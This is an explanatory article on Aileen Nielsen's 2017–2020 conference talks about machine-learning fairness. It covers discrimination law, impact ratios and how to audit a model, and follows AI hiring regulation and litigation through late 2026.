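# Aileen Nielsen's conference talks on fairness and ethics in machine learning

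## The talks, the speaker and the terms they use

Aileen Nielsen is a data scientist and software engineer with a law degree who spoke at technology conferences between 2017 and 2020 about discrimination by machine-learning systems. In machine learning, a program works out its own rules from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A company might give such a program ten years of its hiring decisions and then use it to sort new applications. If the managers who made those decisions favoured men, the program will tend to favour men too, even if nobody at the company wants it to. Nielsen's talks were mainly for people who build these systems, and covered which laws apply to the systems and how builders can check their own work. O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that also ran conferences, published her book on the subject, *Practical Fairness*, in December 2020.

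### The speaker

Nielsen spoke to these audiences as a fellow programmer with legal training. According to PyData's *Aileen Nielsen*, a speaker profile from May 2017, she took degrees in anthropology, law and physics, then worked in corporate law, physics laboratories and New York startups. (PyData is a conference series for people who analyse data, mostly in the programming language Python.) At the time she was an engineer on diabetes-management products at One Drop, a mobile-health company, and had recently spent a few months on the data science team of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign.

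Nielsen did legal work alongside her engineering. In May 2017 she was a member of the New York City Bar Association's Science and Law Committee, which considers how government should regulate new science and computing, and how new science should inform legal practice. She also ran a subcommittee on science-based regulation and deregulation. That November, PyData called her the Science and Law Committee's chair in its biography for her first law and ethics talk.

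### Six appearances

Nielsen spoke on fairness or ethics at six known events. The first was PyData New York, where she gave *The law and ethics of data-driven artificial intelligence*, a non-technical talk about regulation. Five months later, at PyData London, she gave *Be good (and don't be evil)*, on how data scientists can audit their own projects. She expanded that talk's outline into an afternoon tutorial, *How to be fair* (2018), at the Strata Data Conference, which O'Reilly ran with the software company Cloudera.

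The next month she spoke to executives at O'Reilly's Artificial Intelligence Conference in London. That talk, *Refining the Turing test in the quest for AI authenticity* (2018), was about machines that pass for people, a subject that concerns ethics more than fairness. Two years later she spoke to programmers again at the online conference PyData Global. Her talk there, *Open Source Fairness*, was about free software for making models fairer. O'Reilly then interviewed her for *Meet the Expert* (2020), a series of one-hour sessions in which viewers ask a guest questions.

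| Date | Event | Length | Intended audience | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2017 | PyData New York | 40 minutes | Novices in the subject who work with data | Abstract, recording |
| 29 April 2018 | PyData London | 45 minutes | Novices | Abstract, five-part outline, recording |
| 11 September 2018 | Strata, New York | 3½ hours | Data scientists, intermediate level | Outline, recording in four parts, link to code |
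| 11 October 2018 | O'Reilly AI Conference, London | 40 minutes | Chief executives, technology chiefs, product managers, analysts | Abstract, recording |
| 15 November 2020 | PyData Global, online | 30 minutes (standard slot) | Not stated | Abstract, recording released to attendees |
| By 8 December 2020 | O'Reilly's "Meet the Expert", online | 56 minutes | People following changes in business and customer needs | Description, recording |

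Some of these dates are inferred. The listing for the New York talk gives only the weekday, Tuesday, but the conference ran from 27 to 30 November (PyData, 2017), so the talk was on the 28th. PyData's *Conference Schedule* (2018) gives the full date of the London talk. The PyData Global date is when the organisers released the recording, according to PyData Global's *Talk Release Schedule*. Speakers at that conference filmed their talks in advance, and 30 minutes is the standard length for a regular talk in PyData Global's *Our Format* (2020), so Nielsen's video may have been shorter or longer. O'Reilly gives only "December 2020" for the "Meet the Expert" video and no date for the live session. The catalogue record for *Meet the Expert* shows that a library cataloguer had viewed the video by 8 December, so the session took place no later than that.

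The Strata tutorial has "for beginners" in its title, but O'Reilly listed it as intermediate. The labels differ because participants could be new to fairness but needed a basic knowledge of machine learning and of either Python or R, a programming language for statistics.

### What survives of the talks

The abstracts and outlines are good evidence of what Nielsen meant to cover and in what order, but much weaker evidence of what she said about those topics. PyData planned to notify its New York speakers on 22 September 2017, so she probably wrote her proposal more than two months before the talk, and she may have dropped or added topics in between.

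PyVideo's *Aileen Nielsen*, a page in an index of programming-conference videos, lists her 2017 New York talk and her April 2018 London talk. The individual entries, PyVideo's *The law and ethics of data driven artificial intelligence* and PyVideo's *Be good (and don't be evil)*, repeat her short descriptions and have no transcript. O'Reilly sold its conference recordings as large compilations. The Strata tutorial is near the end of O'Reilly's *Strata Data Conference* (2018), and the executive talk is in O'Reilly's *The Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2018). The organisers of PyData Global promised recordings to paying attendees, and in PyData Global's *Getting started* they postponed the decision on whether to release them publicly.

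Of these talks, the Strata tutorial left the most material available. On the morning of the session, Nielsen posted a link to a repository of demonstration code in the comments under the listing. Nearly three weeks later, a reader asked there for the slides. No reply appears, and the comments are now closed.

Nielsen does not appear to have taught fairness at PyCon, the main conference of the Python community. PyVideo has ten titles under her name, and only the two already mentioned concern fairness or ethics. The others are technical, several of them on time series (data recorded at successive moments, such as daily sales). Manojit Nandi and J. Henry Hinnefeld gave the fairness talks that turn up in the archive for PyCon 2019, *Measures and Mismeasures of algorithmic fairness* (2019) and *Measuring Model Fairness* (2019). PyVideo's list is incomplete, since it also omits four of the six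 appearances in the table, but it suggests that fairness was a second subject for Nielsen and that conferences mostly booked her for her technical work. On the day of the London executive talk, she had already given a session on time series before lunch, according to O'Reilly's *Aileen Nielsen* (2018).

Several of the O'Reilly pages from 2018 describe Nielsen as the author of a 2019 book on time series and of "an upcoming book, Practical Fairness, (summer 2020)". Someone evidently replaced the biography later and left the conference date unchanged. O'Reilly's Strata speaker page exists in two versions, and what looks like the older one, O'Reilly's *Aileen Nielsen* (2018), mentions no book. PyData's biography for the April 2018 talk mentions none either. Nielsen may already have been planning *Practical Fairness* when she taught the Strata tutorial, but these pages are not evidence of it.

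The later biography also lists her as a fellow in law and technology at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, but Thomson Reuters calls her a professor there.

### Protected attributes and two kinds of discrimination

The talks assume familiarity with some terms from US discrimination law. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids or restricts unequal treatment. Programmers sometimes define the idea more strictly. In *Evaluating fairness in machine learning with PyMC3*, a talk in the same London room the day before Nielsen's, Oliver Laslett described protected variables as ones "which should not influence decision making". That works as an ideal for the decision itself but is a poor guide to what data to keep, because an employer with no record of applicants' sex cannot easily find out whether its hiring disadvantages women.

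*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. A manager who rejects a woman because she is a woman has done this, and so has a programmer who writes a rule that takes ten points off every woman's score.

*Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral-looking practice harms one protected group more than another without adequate justification, even if no one intended to discriminate. The US Supreme Court recognised this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company had required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. The Court held that the company had broken the law regardless of its intentions.

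Disparate impact is usually the harder of these ideas to deal with in machine learning, because of *proxies*. A proxy is a permitted input that is correlated with a protected attribute and can stand in for it. For example, a postcode can stand in for race where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods. Even after someone deletes the "race" column from a dataset, the program can recover much of the same information from the remaining columns.

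### A worked example: 100 applicants

The following numbers are invented and come from none of Nielsen's talks. Fifty men and fifty women apply to a company, which hires 30 of the men and 10 of the women. The selection rate for each group is the number hired divided by the number who applied:

- men: 30 / 50 = 60%
- women: 10 / 50 = 20%

The *impact ratio* is the selection rate of the less selected group divided by that of the more selected group. Here it is 0.20 / 0.60, or 0.33, so a female applicant had a third of a male applicant's chance of getting a job. Programmers also call it the disparate impact ratio. Presenters at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, used that name for the example metric in their software talk.

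A common warning threshold is 0.8, which lawyers call the four-fifths rule. US federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in guidelines on how employers select staff. Having hired 30 men, the company would have had to hire 24 women to reach it (24 / 50 = 48%, and 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8).

Suppose instead that a program made these decisions, and that its programmer had deleted the column for sex. The program might have learned to prefer applicants with no long gap in their employment. If 30 of the men and 10 of the women had an unbroken work history, it would have hired the same 40 people without any data on sex, because the employment gap served as a proxy. Whether the company has broken the law depends on more than these numbers. If a manager chose the rule to keep women out, this is disparate treatment, even if the wording is neutral. If nobody intended that, the question becomes one of disparate impact,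 and the company gets a chance to justify the rule.

A ratio below 0.8 is a warning rather than proof of unlawful discrimination, mainly because US employment law lets an employer defend a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary to the business. A haulage firm that hires only people with a lorry licence may have a very low ratio and still have a good defence. A firm that insists on unbroken employment for the same job would find its rule harder to defend. Even a good defence can fail if the applicants show that the employer refused to use another method that would have served it as well with less harm.

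Small numbers are another reason for caution. If the example had only five men and five women, with three men and one woman hired, the ratio would still be 0.33. But a random draw of four people from those ten would include at most one woman about 26% of the time. With the original hundred applicants, a random draw of 40 would include ten women or fewer only about once in 24,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation in that case.

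A ratio above 0.8 does not rule out discrimination either. A company can hire men and women at equal rates and still reject one woman because of her sex, which is disparate treatment. The ratio can also be close to 1 when most people succeed, even if rejection rates differ widely. If a bank approves 98% of men and 90% of women for an account, the impact ratio is 0.92, but the bank rejects women five times as often as men (10% against 2%).

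An employer who finds a ratio of 0.33 cannot raise it by adding points to women's scores. That would treat applicants differently by sex, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 specifically forbids adjusting employment test scores in this way. The usual remedy is to check whether the job needs the rule that produced the gap.

The impact ratio is also only one measure of fairness, and it suits some decisions poorly. Hinnefeld planned to tell his PyCon audience that the choice of metric depends on where a model is used. Nielsen took the same view when she answered a reader's question for DataTalks.Club's *Practical Fairness* (2022), about a year and a half after the last of these talks. She wrote that the right measure depends, among other things, on how high the stakes are, which mistakes are most worrying, and whether there is a historical reason to go beyond formal equality. She would not necessarily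 use the same measure for a life-saving medical system and for a shop that lawfully charges some customers more than others.

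## The 2017 and 2018 talks on law and public expectations

When Nielsen gave *The law and ethics of data-driven artificial intelligence* in November 2017, few US laws mentioned AI. In the abstract, she called this "a watershed moment" for the law. She wrote that judges and officials had been more likely to use algorithms in their own decisions than to rule on how other people used them, but that this would soon change. She planned to review how the law had treated earlier decision-making technologies and use that history to infer what the US and Europe would probably do next.

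The abstract has no example of officials using algorithms, but sentencing is an obvious one. By 2017, judges in several US states were reading risk scores from commercial software before sentencing defendants. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed this even though the defendant could not find out how the vendor weighted its inputs, but it required the reports to carry warnings about the scores' limits. Since a few courts had already ruled on such software, Nielsen's claim is best read as saying that rulings were rare compared with how commonly the software was used.

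The abstract also doesn't name an earlier technology. Credit scoring would fit her argument. US lenders were already using statistical scores when Congress banned discrimination in lending in 1974, and two years later Congress gave rejected applicants the right to know the reasons. Lawmakers have roughly followed the same path with AI, acting well after the technology was in use and starting with notices and explanations.

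One of the two disputes in the abstract concerned self-driving cars. Companies wanted to test them on public roads, and a state that required permits could lose those companies to a state that did not. Uber moved its test cars from San Francisco to Arizona in December 2016 after California revoked their registrations. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop states from setting their own design and performance standards for self-driving cars, but the Senate never passed it.

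### The suit over testing websites

In the other dispute, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued for the right to investigate discrimination by algorithms in employment, lending and housing. The case was almost certainly *Sandvig v. Sessions*, which became *Sandvig v. Barr* when the attorney general changed. The ACLU filed it in June 2016 for Christian Sandvig, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of Illinois, and the publisher of the news site The Intercept, according to the University of Michigan's *What court decision on research to expose online discrimination means*.

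The researchers wanted to run paired tests online, as civil rights groups had long done offline. In a paired test, a Black tester and a white tester with matching qualifications apply for the same job or flat, and the organisers compare the responses. On a job website, researchers can invent profiles that differ only in signs of race or sex and see how the site ranks them.

Many websites forbid false profiles in their terms of service. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access, and the Department of Justice believed that breaking a site's terms could count. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Sandvig v. Barr* (2016) notes that this reading probably makes nearly every internet user a criminal. The researchers argued that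 the law violated their right to free speech.

Four months after Nielsen's talk, a judge dismissed some of the claims but let the case proceed (ACLU, 2018). By the final ruling in March 2020, the case was narrower than in Nielsen's abstract. The opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia describes the researchers' plan to test employment websites for race and gender discrimination. Judge John Bates held that breaking a site's terms was not a crime under the hacking law. Because the researchers therefore did not risk prosecution, he dismissed their suit as moot without deciding the free-speech question. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020), on Eric Goldman's blog, still counts the ruling as a win for the researchers.

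After the ruling, a website could still bring a civil claim, as Engadget's *Court finds algorithm bias studies don't violate US anti-hacking law* (2020) noted. In 2021 the Supreme Court read the hacking law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who had searched a police database in exchange for money. In its *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing*, the ACLU takes the decision to mean that breaking terms of service is not enough for liability under that law. This is slightly stronger than what the Court wrote, since a footnote leaves open whether contracts and policies can ever limit "authorization". Even so, researchers are much safer from prosecution than they were in 2017, though websites can still sue them for breach of contract or close their accounts.

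### European and US law in late 2017

The EU had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it was due to apply from May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the American Bar Association's *SciTech Lawyer Fall 2017* (2017), an issue on AI for lawyers, Kay Firth-Butterfield discussed Europe's demand for transparency when automated systems decide against consumers.

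The US had no equivalent. Ordinary discrimination law covered hiring, lending and housing whether a person or a program made the decision, but an applicant first had to discover that a program was involved. New York City was considering a law on its own agencies' software. According to slides by Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who worked on the issue, the original draft dates from 16 August 2017 and the resulting Local Law 49 from 11 January 2018. The draft would have made agencies publish source code, but the final law instead set up a task force to study the matter. Stoyanovich argues in the slides that publishing code is often insufficient and that transparency also requires information about the data.

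Part of Nielsen's forecast was therefore fairly safe, because Europe had already fixed a date and the New York bill had been public for three months. The abstract also does not say what the new decisions would be, so later events can confirm that lawmakers acted but can hardly show that she foresaw how.

### Enacted rules and enforced rules

The city went further with Local Law 144, which covers hiring and promotion and has been in effect since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity every year. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep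 using the tool.

Employers can also easily fall outside the law's scope. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. A company whose recruiters give the score the same weight as other factors can decide that it needs no audit. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. It could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers outside its scope don't have to publish a report.

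The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. DLA Piper reports that the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

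The department now has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, and a bigger budget. The law firm WilmerHale's warning to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), includes algorithmic decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October he presented an AI strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. These are signs of intent, but fines under Local Law 144 would be better evidence. Illinois has had a broader rule since 1 January 2026. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that it requires notice of AI in employment decisions and forbids discriminatory uses.

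The EU's AI Act, the most ambitious law of the group, entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties that start in stages. The duties that matter most for hiring fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, who must, among other things, check their training data for bias and allow for human oversight. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Providers of high-risk AI built into regulated products have until 2028. The same amendment widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That change is already in force and should help auditors, who need data on protected attributes.

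Colorado retreated further. Its 2024 AI Act was the first US law to put broad duties on both developers and users of high-risk AI, including a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in court, and a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, so the original never took effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Companies must still disclose and document automated tools that materially influence important decisions. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

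As of 5 December 2026, the replacement is not in force either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautions that it is due to start on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the replacement voids contract terms under which one party would cover another's liability for that other party's own discrimination with such tools. This provision may matter a good deal to software buyers.

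Federal policy has moved away from disparate impact, the rule against neutral practices that harm a group without justification. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, published guidance on applying that rule to hiring software, but it withdrew the guidance in January 2025. That April President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in September the commission moved to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. Because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, job applicants can still sue under the Civil Rights Act, though at their own expense and with less help from the government.

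The main test of that route is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes personnel software, in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Workday is not the employer, so the case also tests whether a vendor can be liable for its customers' rejections of job applicants. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She has since refused another request to dismiss claims, Sellers reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026).

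More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want. The company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. It also says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This second argument is weak on its own, because most applicants to most jobs get rejection or silence, and a disparity would appear in how often each age group gets them. But by Workday's account the plaintiffs have a similar problem, because their expert had no age data to analyse. New York's audits would not fill the gap, as they cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

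The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Nielsen was right that lawmakers and judges would turn their attention to algorithms, but for private employers this has happened more slowly than the "soon" she predicted. Nine years after her talk, most of the rules that affect hiring software are recent, postponed or lightly enforced.

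### Authenticity and the 2018 executive talk

*Refining the Turing test in the quest for AI authenticity* addressed a different public demand, for authenticity in AI. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge questions a person and a machine by text, and the machine does well if the judge cannot tell them apart. By October 2018 Nielsen saw a problem with machines that do well on this test. Her short abstract on O'Reilly's site mentions political chatbots, robotically handwritten notes and customer service agents that people would soon be unable to tell from humans. In the longer description, she told business leaders that law and consumer behaviour "increasingly require a more 'authentic' AI", and that the profits from fakery were limited.

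She did not define "authentic" there, and the description supports several meanings. Her complaint about the "fake out" suggests that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. She also objected that companies were replacing human work with lower-quality machine work, which suggests a standard of quality that a chatbot could fail even if it disclosed that it was a machine. Her call for "less eery" AI suggests a third meaning, that machines should imitate people less closely. A company could meet one of these standards and fail the others, so it matters which of them the law required and consumers wanted.

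Laws have mostly required disclosure. Thirteen days before the talk, California's governor signed a law against using an undisclosed bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It took effect in July 2019. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that makes businesses disclose their use of generative AI when a customer asks, and California now requires similar notices from companion chatbots that users could mistake for humans. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious. The July amendment kept Article 50's starting date of 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt, so disclosure is binding in Europe more than a year before the anti-bias duties for hiring software. New York City's chatbot rules are still only proposals, according to WilmerHale.

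None of these disclosure rules ensures that a chatbot works well, and once users know it is a machine, its developers can make it sound as human as they like.

Consumer behaviour fits her claim less well. In a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial company, Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) found that sales chatbots did as well as proficient human workers when customers did not know they were machines. Telling customers at the start cut purchases by almost 80%. Customers evidently cared whether they were talking to a person, which supports Nielsen, but the result also gave companies a strong reason not to disclose their chatbots, which is partly why disclosure laws are useful. After 2022, huge numbers of people chose to use chatbots they knew were machines, so any fatigue with obvious AI did not stop them.

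*Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (Collins, 2026) offers a better description of the public mood. Drawing on Reddit posts about AI, Collins argues that judging whether something came from a person or a machine has become an everyday task, and that people combine questions of authenticity with questions of deception. To give an example that is not his, someone may enjoy an openly artificial picture but resent a machine-written condolence letter that a friend signed. Reddit users are a self-selected group, so the essay cannot establish how common each attitude is, but it suggests that executives who took Nielsen's talk as advice to make AI more human would have misread much of the demand.

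## The 2018 talk and tutorial on auditing a data project

Between her law talk in 2017 and her executive talk in October 2018, Nielsen twice taught programmers how to check their own projects for discrimination. Her central claim, as she wrote in the abstract for *Be good (and don't be evil)*, was that "it is easy to unintentionally create discriminatory code". In April she wrote that machine learning was "likely" reproducing existing prejudices or making them worse, and by September, when she taught *How to be fair* at Strata, she made the same claim without the word "likely".

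The outlines of the talk and the tutorial list the same five stages in almost the same words. For the three-and-a-half-hour tutorial, Nielsen added news stories, a short introduction to legal concepts and how they apply to building models, and hands-on code in Python and R.

Nielsen named no datasets, cases or software in either outline. Mark Needham (2018) recalled in *PyData London 2018 Conference Experience Report* that she went through many examples of unconscious bias getting into algorithms, and that towards the end someone cited *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book about harmful scoring systems. He didn't list the examples, so illustrations of her stages have to come from other people's work.

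### Finding the data

Nielsen's first stage was "data discovery". She was concerned that bad or incomplete datasets lead to discriminatory models. She advised analysts to examine and balance their data before it enters the data pipeline, the sequence from collecting data through cleaning and modelling to using the result. In practice, this means counting the examples for each group and each outcome, then finding more of whatever is scarce.

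This advice suited the way companies worked. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people on machine-learning teams at ten major companies and surveyed 267 practitioners. Many interviewees said their teams saw the training data as the most important place to intervene, whereas academic researchers mostly took the dataset as given and tried to correct the algorithm. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more data. One team found that its image-captioning program often labelled female doctors as nurses, and traced the errors to imbalances in the training data. A team member credited the discovery to a carefully designed set of test images.

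An analyst can only balance groups that someone has thought to count. A technical director in the same study pointed out that the relevant division in automated essay marking might be between native and non-native speakers, which a check by sex and ethnicity would miss.

Balancing the number of men and women in the data also doesn't correct prejudice in the recorded outcomes. In his PyCon slides, Hinnefeld separated sample bias, where a protected attribute affects who is in the data, from label bias, where it affects the outcome recorded for them. Hiring decisions by managers who favoured men have label bias. Adding more women whom those managers rejected would give the program more examples of the prejudice.

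### Processing the data

At the second stage, an analyst discards incomplete records, merges categories and computes new columns. Each of these steps can harm a group. If people in one group leave a question blank more often, deleting incomplete forms removes a larger share of that group. New columns can become proxies for group membership, for example when the analyst turns a list of employment dates into a yes/no column for "career gap".

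Nielsen proposed examining the processing steps to keep discriminatory inputs out of the model. In the outlines, she did not specify how to do this, but an analyst could compare the groups before and after each step and test how well each new column predicts a protected attribute. US lenders do something similar. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people, including engineers, lawyers and regulators, about how financial institutions test for discrimination. A former regulator described red, yellow and green lists of inputs. Modellers may not use the red inputs, the yellow ones need further analysis, and the green ones have a clear connection to creditworthiness.

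Reviewing columns one at a time can miss a proxy spread across several of them. According to *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), common fixes such as removing sensitive attributes also often have little practical impact, and at worst increase the disparities the analyst wanted to reduce.

Nielsen also warned about privacy leaks at this stage. A model can treat every group equally and still expose someone's ethnicity or health. One lender in the study by Black and colleagues faced this risk with its "automatic bias estimator", which let modellers check a draft model without seeing anyone's race. A modeller who ran it 150 times could, in theory, work out the hidden information, so the lender limited the number of runs.

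As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose a tool reports that a model accepts 10 of 50 women, or 20%. A modeller changes one applicant's rejection to an acceptance and runs the tool again. If the women's rate is now 22%, that applicant is a woman. An analyst who only checked the files for names and addresses would miss this leak, because neither report identifies anyone on its own.

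### Choosing and testing a model

For the modelling stage, Nielsen planned to show that the choice of model can itself lead to discrimination, and that some designs are more vulnerable than others to discriminatory data. For example, a written test might predict job performance well for native speakers but underrate everyone else. A model that applies one simple formula to all applicants will mostly fit the larger group. A more flexible model could learn that the test predicts performance differently for each group, but it could also learn more of the prejudice in past decisions.

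The lenders' experience supports her point about choice. Most of those who described their methods to Black and colleagues relied on "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one input, retrain the model and see whether the disparity shrinks. A few said they searched thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the original. Such a search is useful only because models with nearly the same performance can treat groups quite differently.

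Nielsen advised testing the model and examining its final parameters, and she gave instructions for several common model types. In a linear model the analyst reads the weight on each input, and in a decision tree the rules at each branch. Reading parameters can mislead when inputs overlap. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) made an artificial dataset in which column B was always twice column A. Their decision tree used only A. Someone reading the tree would conclude that B didn't matter, although the two columns contain the same information. If B were a protected attribute, the tree would appear to ignore it while using a perfect proxy for it.

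### Why the finished model needs an audit

Nielsen then warned that a model could still discriminate after all these checks. One reason, she later wrote in *Model Auditing for Fairness and Discrimination*, a chapter of *Practical Fairness*, is that large or complex systems have problems their builders cannot easily anticipate. Her remedy in both outlines was a black-box audit, which tests a model through its inputs and outputs without looking inside it.

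The following example is invented and not Nielsen's. Fifty women and fifty men apply for a job. A programmer removes sex from the data but keeps "career gap", and the model rejects everyone with a gap.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Applicants with a career gap | 40 | 5 |
| Accepted | 10 | 45 |
| Acceptance rate | 20% | 90% |

The data has equal numbers of women and men, the employment dates may all be accurate, and the model's only rule does not mention sex. If an auditor switched the recorded sex on every application and ran the model again, no decision would change, because the model never receives that information. The auditor finds the problem only by comparing the acceptance rates of women and men, which give an impact ratio of 0.22. This comparison requires a separate record of applicants' sex.

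Group rates reveal a disparity but not which inputs produced it, and a real model may have dozens. Adler and colleagues designed a method that helps with this. The usual way to measure an input's influence is to replace it with random noise and see how much accuracy the model loses. They call this *direct influence*, and for sex in the example it is zero. To measure *indirect influence*, they change the other columns as little as possible until nobody can use them to predict sex, then run the same model on the altered data:

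indirect influence of sex = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data

They measure how predictable sex is by the *balanced error rate*, the average of the error rates for each group. If someone guesses that applicants with a career gap are women and the rest are men, and is wrong about 20% of the women and 10% of the men, the balanced error rate is 15%. Tossing a coin would give 50%. The auditor alters the data until even the best guess has a balanced error rate close to 50%.

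For a yes/no column and two groups, the method moves both groups' rates to the midpoint. Here 80% of women and 10% of men have a gap, so the target is 45%, or 22 to 23 people in each group. The auditor removes the gap from 17 or 18 women and gives one to 17 or 18 men. The model now accepts 27 or 28 people from each group, and about 35 of its 100 decisions have changed. Adler and colleagues also propose measuring accuracy against the model's original decisions, and on that measure the indirect influence of sex is about 35 percentage points.

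Adler and colleagues found a similar contrast in real census data on 48,842 people, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Sex had practically no effect on a decision tree's predictions when measured with an earlier method for detecting direct influence. When they removed the traces of sex from the other columns, 13% of the predictions changed.

Their method alters each column separately, so a combination of columns may still reveal sex, and it gives noisy results for inaccurate models. The score measures how much a model depends on sex but not which sex it harms, so an auditor still needs the group rates. The score also can't show whether the employer has a good reason for its rule. algofairness' *Auditing Black Box Models*, a hands-on tutorial by the software's developers, adds that an auditor has to decide whether to record race as white/non-white or with more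 categories.

Nielsen promised "existing Python language solutions" for the audit, and several existed by 2018. PyPI's *Sample Implementation of Gradient Feature Auditing (GFA)* provides code to run the method on a dataset. Another package, FairML, needs only a model and some sample data, according to Fast Forward Labs' *fairml auditing black box predictive models* (2017). Its basic calculation handles only linear relations between columns, but an extension handles more complicated ones. In *speaking at qcon london on auditing algorithms* (2016), on her blog mathbabe, O'Neil recommended the FairTest toolkit but noted that it seemed to lack real tools for data without protected attributes.

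### New research and the talks about metrics

Nielsen planned to end both sessions with recent papers by computer scientists and sociologists, but the outlines don't give their titles. Laslett's fairness talk the day before hers gives some idea of what was current. Spaul (2018), in *Notes from PyData London 2018*, lists two papers from it, one on risk assessment in criminal justice and one on *counterfactual fairness*. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. This is a stricter test than changing only the person's recorded group. For example, a model might reject a woman for a career gap that she has because employers and families expect mothers to stay at home. As a man, she might not have had the gap, and the model would then have accepted her. Nobody can observe that other career, so the analyst has to assume how sex affects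 each input.

Laslett organised his talk around measurement, using a statistical model to estimate how protected variables affect a program's output. Nandi took a similar approach at a PyData conference later in 2018. He set aside ten minutes for three families of measures and most of the remaining time for their weaknesses, including their delayed effects on the people they are supposed to help. Anti-classification measures require that a model not use protected attributes, parity measures require equal rates across groups, and calibration measures require that a given score mean the same thing in every group. The career-gap model passes an anti-classification test but fails a parity test, so an analyst who had seen only Nielsen's outline would not know which result to believe.

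That is the main gap in her outlines. She tells analysts where in a project to look, but an auditor who compares 20% with 90% has already chosen a measure, and someone else might compare only the qualified applicants. A programmer who knows all of Nandi's measures, though, may apply them only to the finished model and overlook the processing step that created the proxy. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* supports Nielsen on this point, linking the poor results of many fixes to a narrow focus on a few points in the pipeline.

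A PyData speaker took a similarly broad view in 2017, covering biased inputs, leaks of sensitive information, hidden use of protected attributes and black-box testing, according to PyVideo's *Fairness and transparency in machine learning*. Nielsen's outlines differ mainly in that they follow the order of an analyst's work.

### Whether analysts can act on what they find

An obvious objection is that people in Nielsen's audience often had neither the data for an audit nor the authority to change a product. She partly accepted this in the preface to *Practical Fairness*, where she wrote that data scientists were increasingly aware of fairness problems but "not adequately empowered" to act, and that legal, economic and social solutions were needed too.

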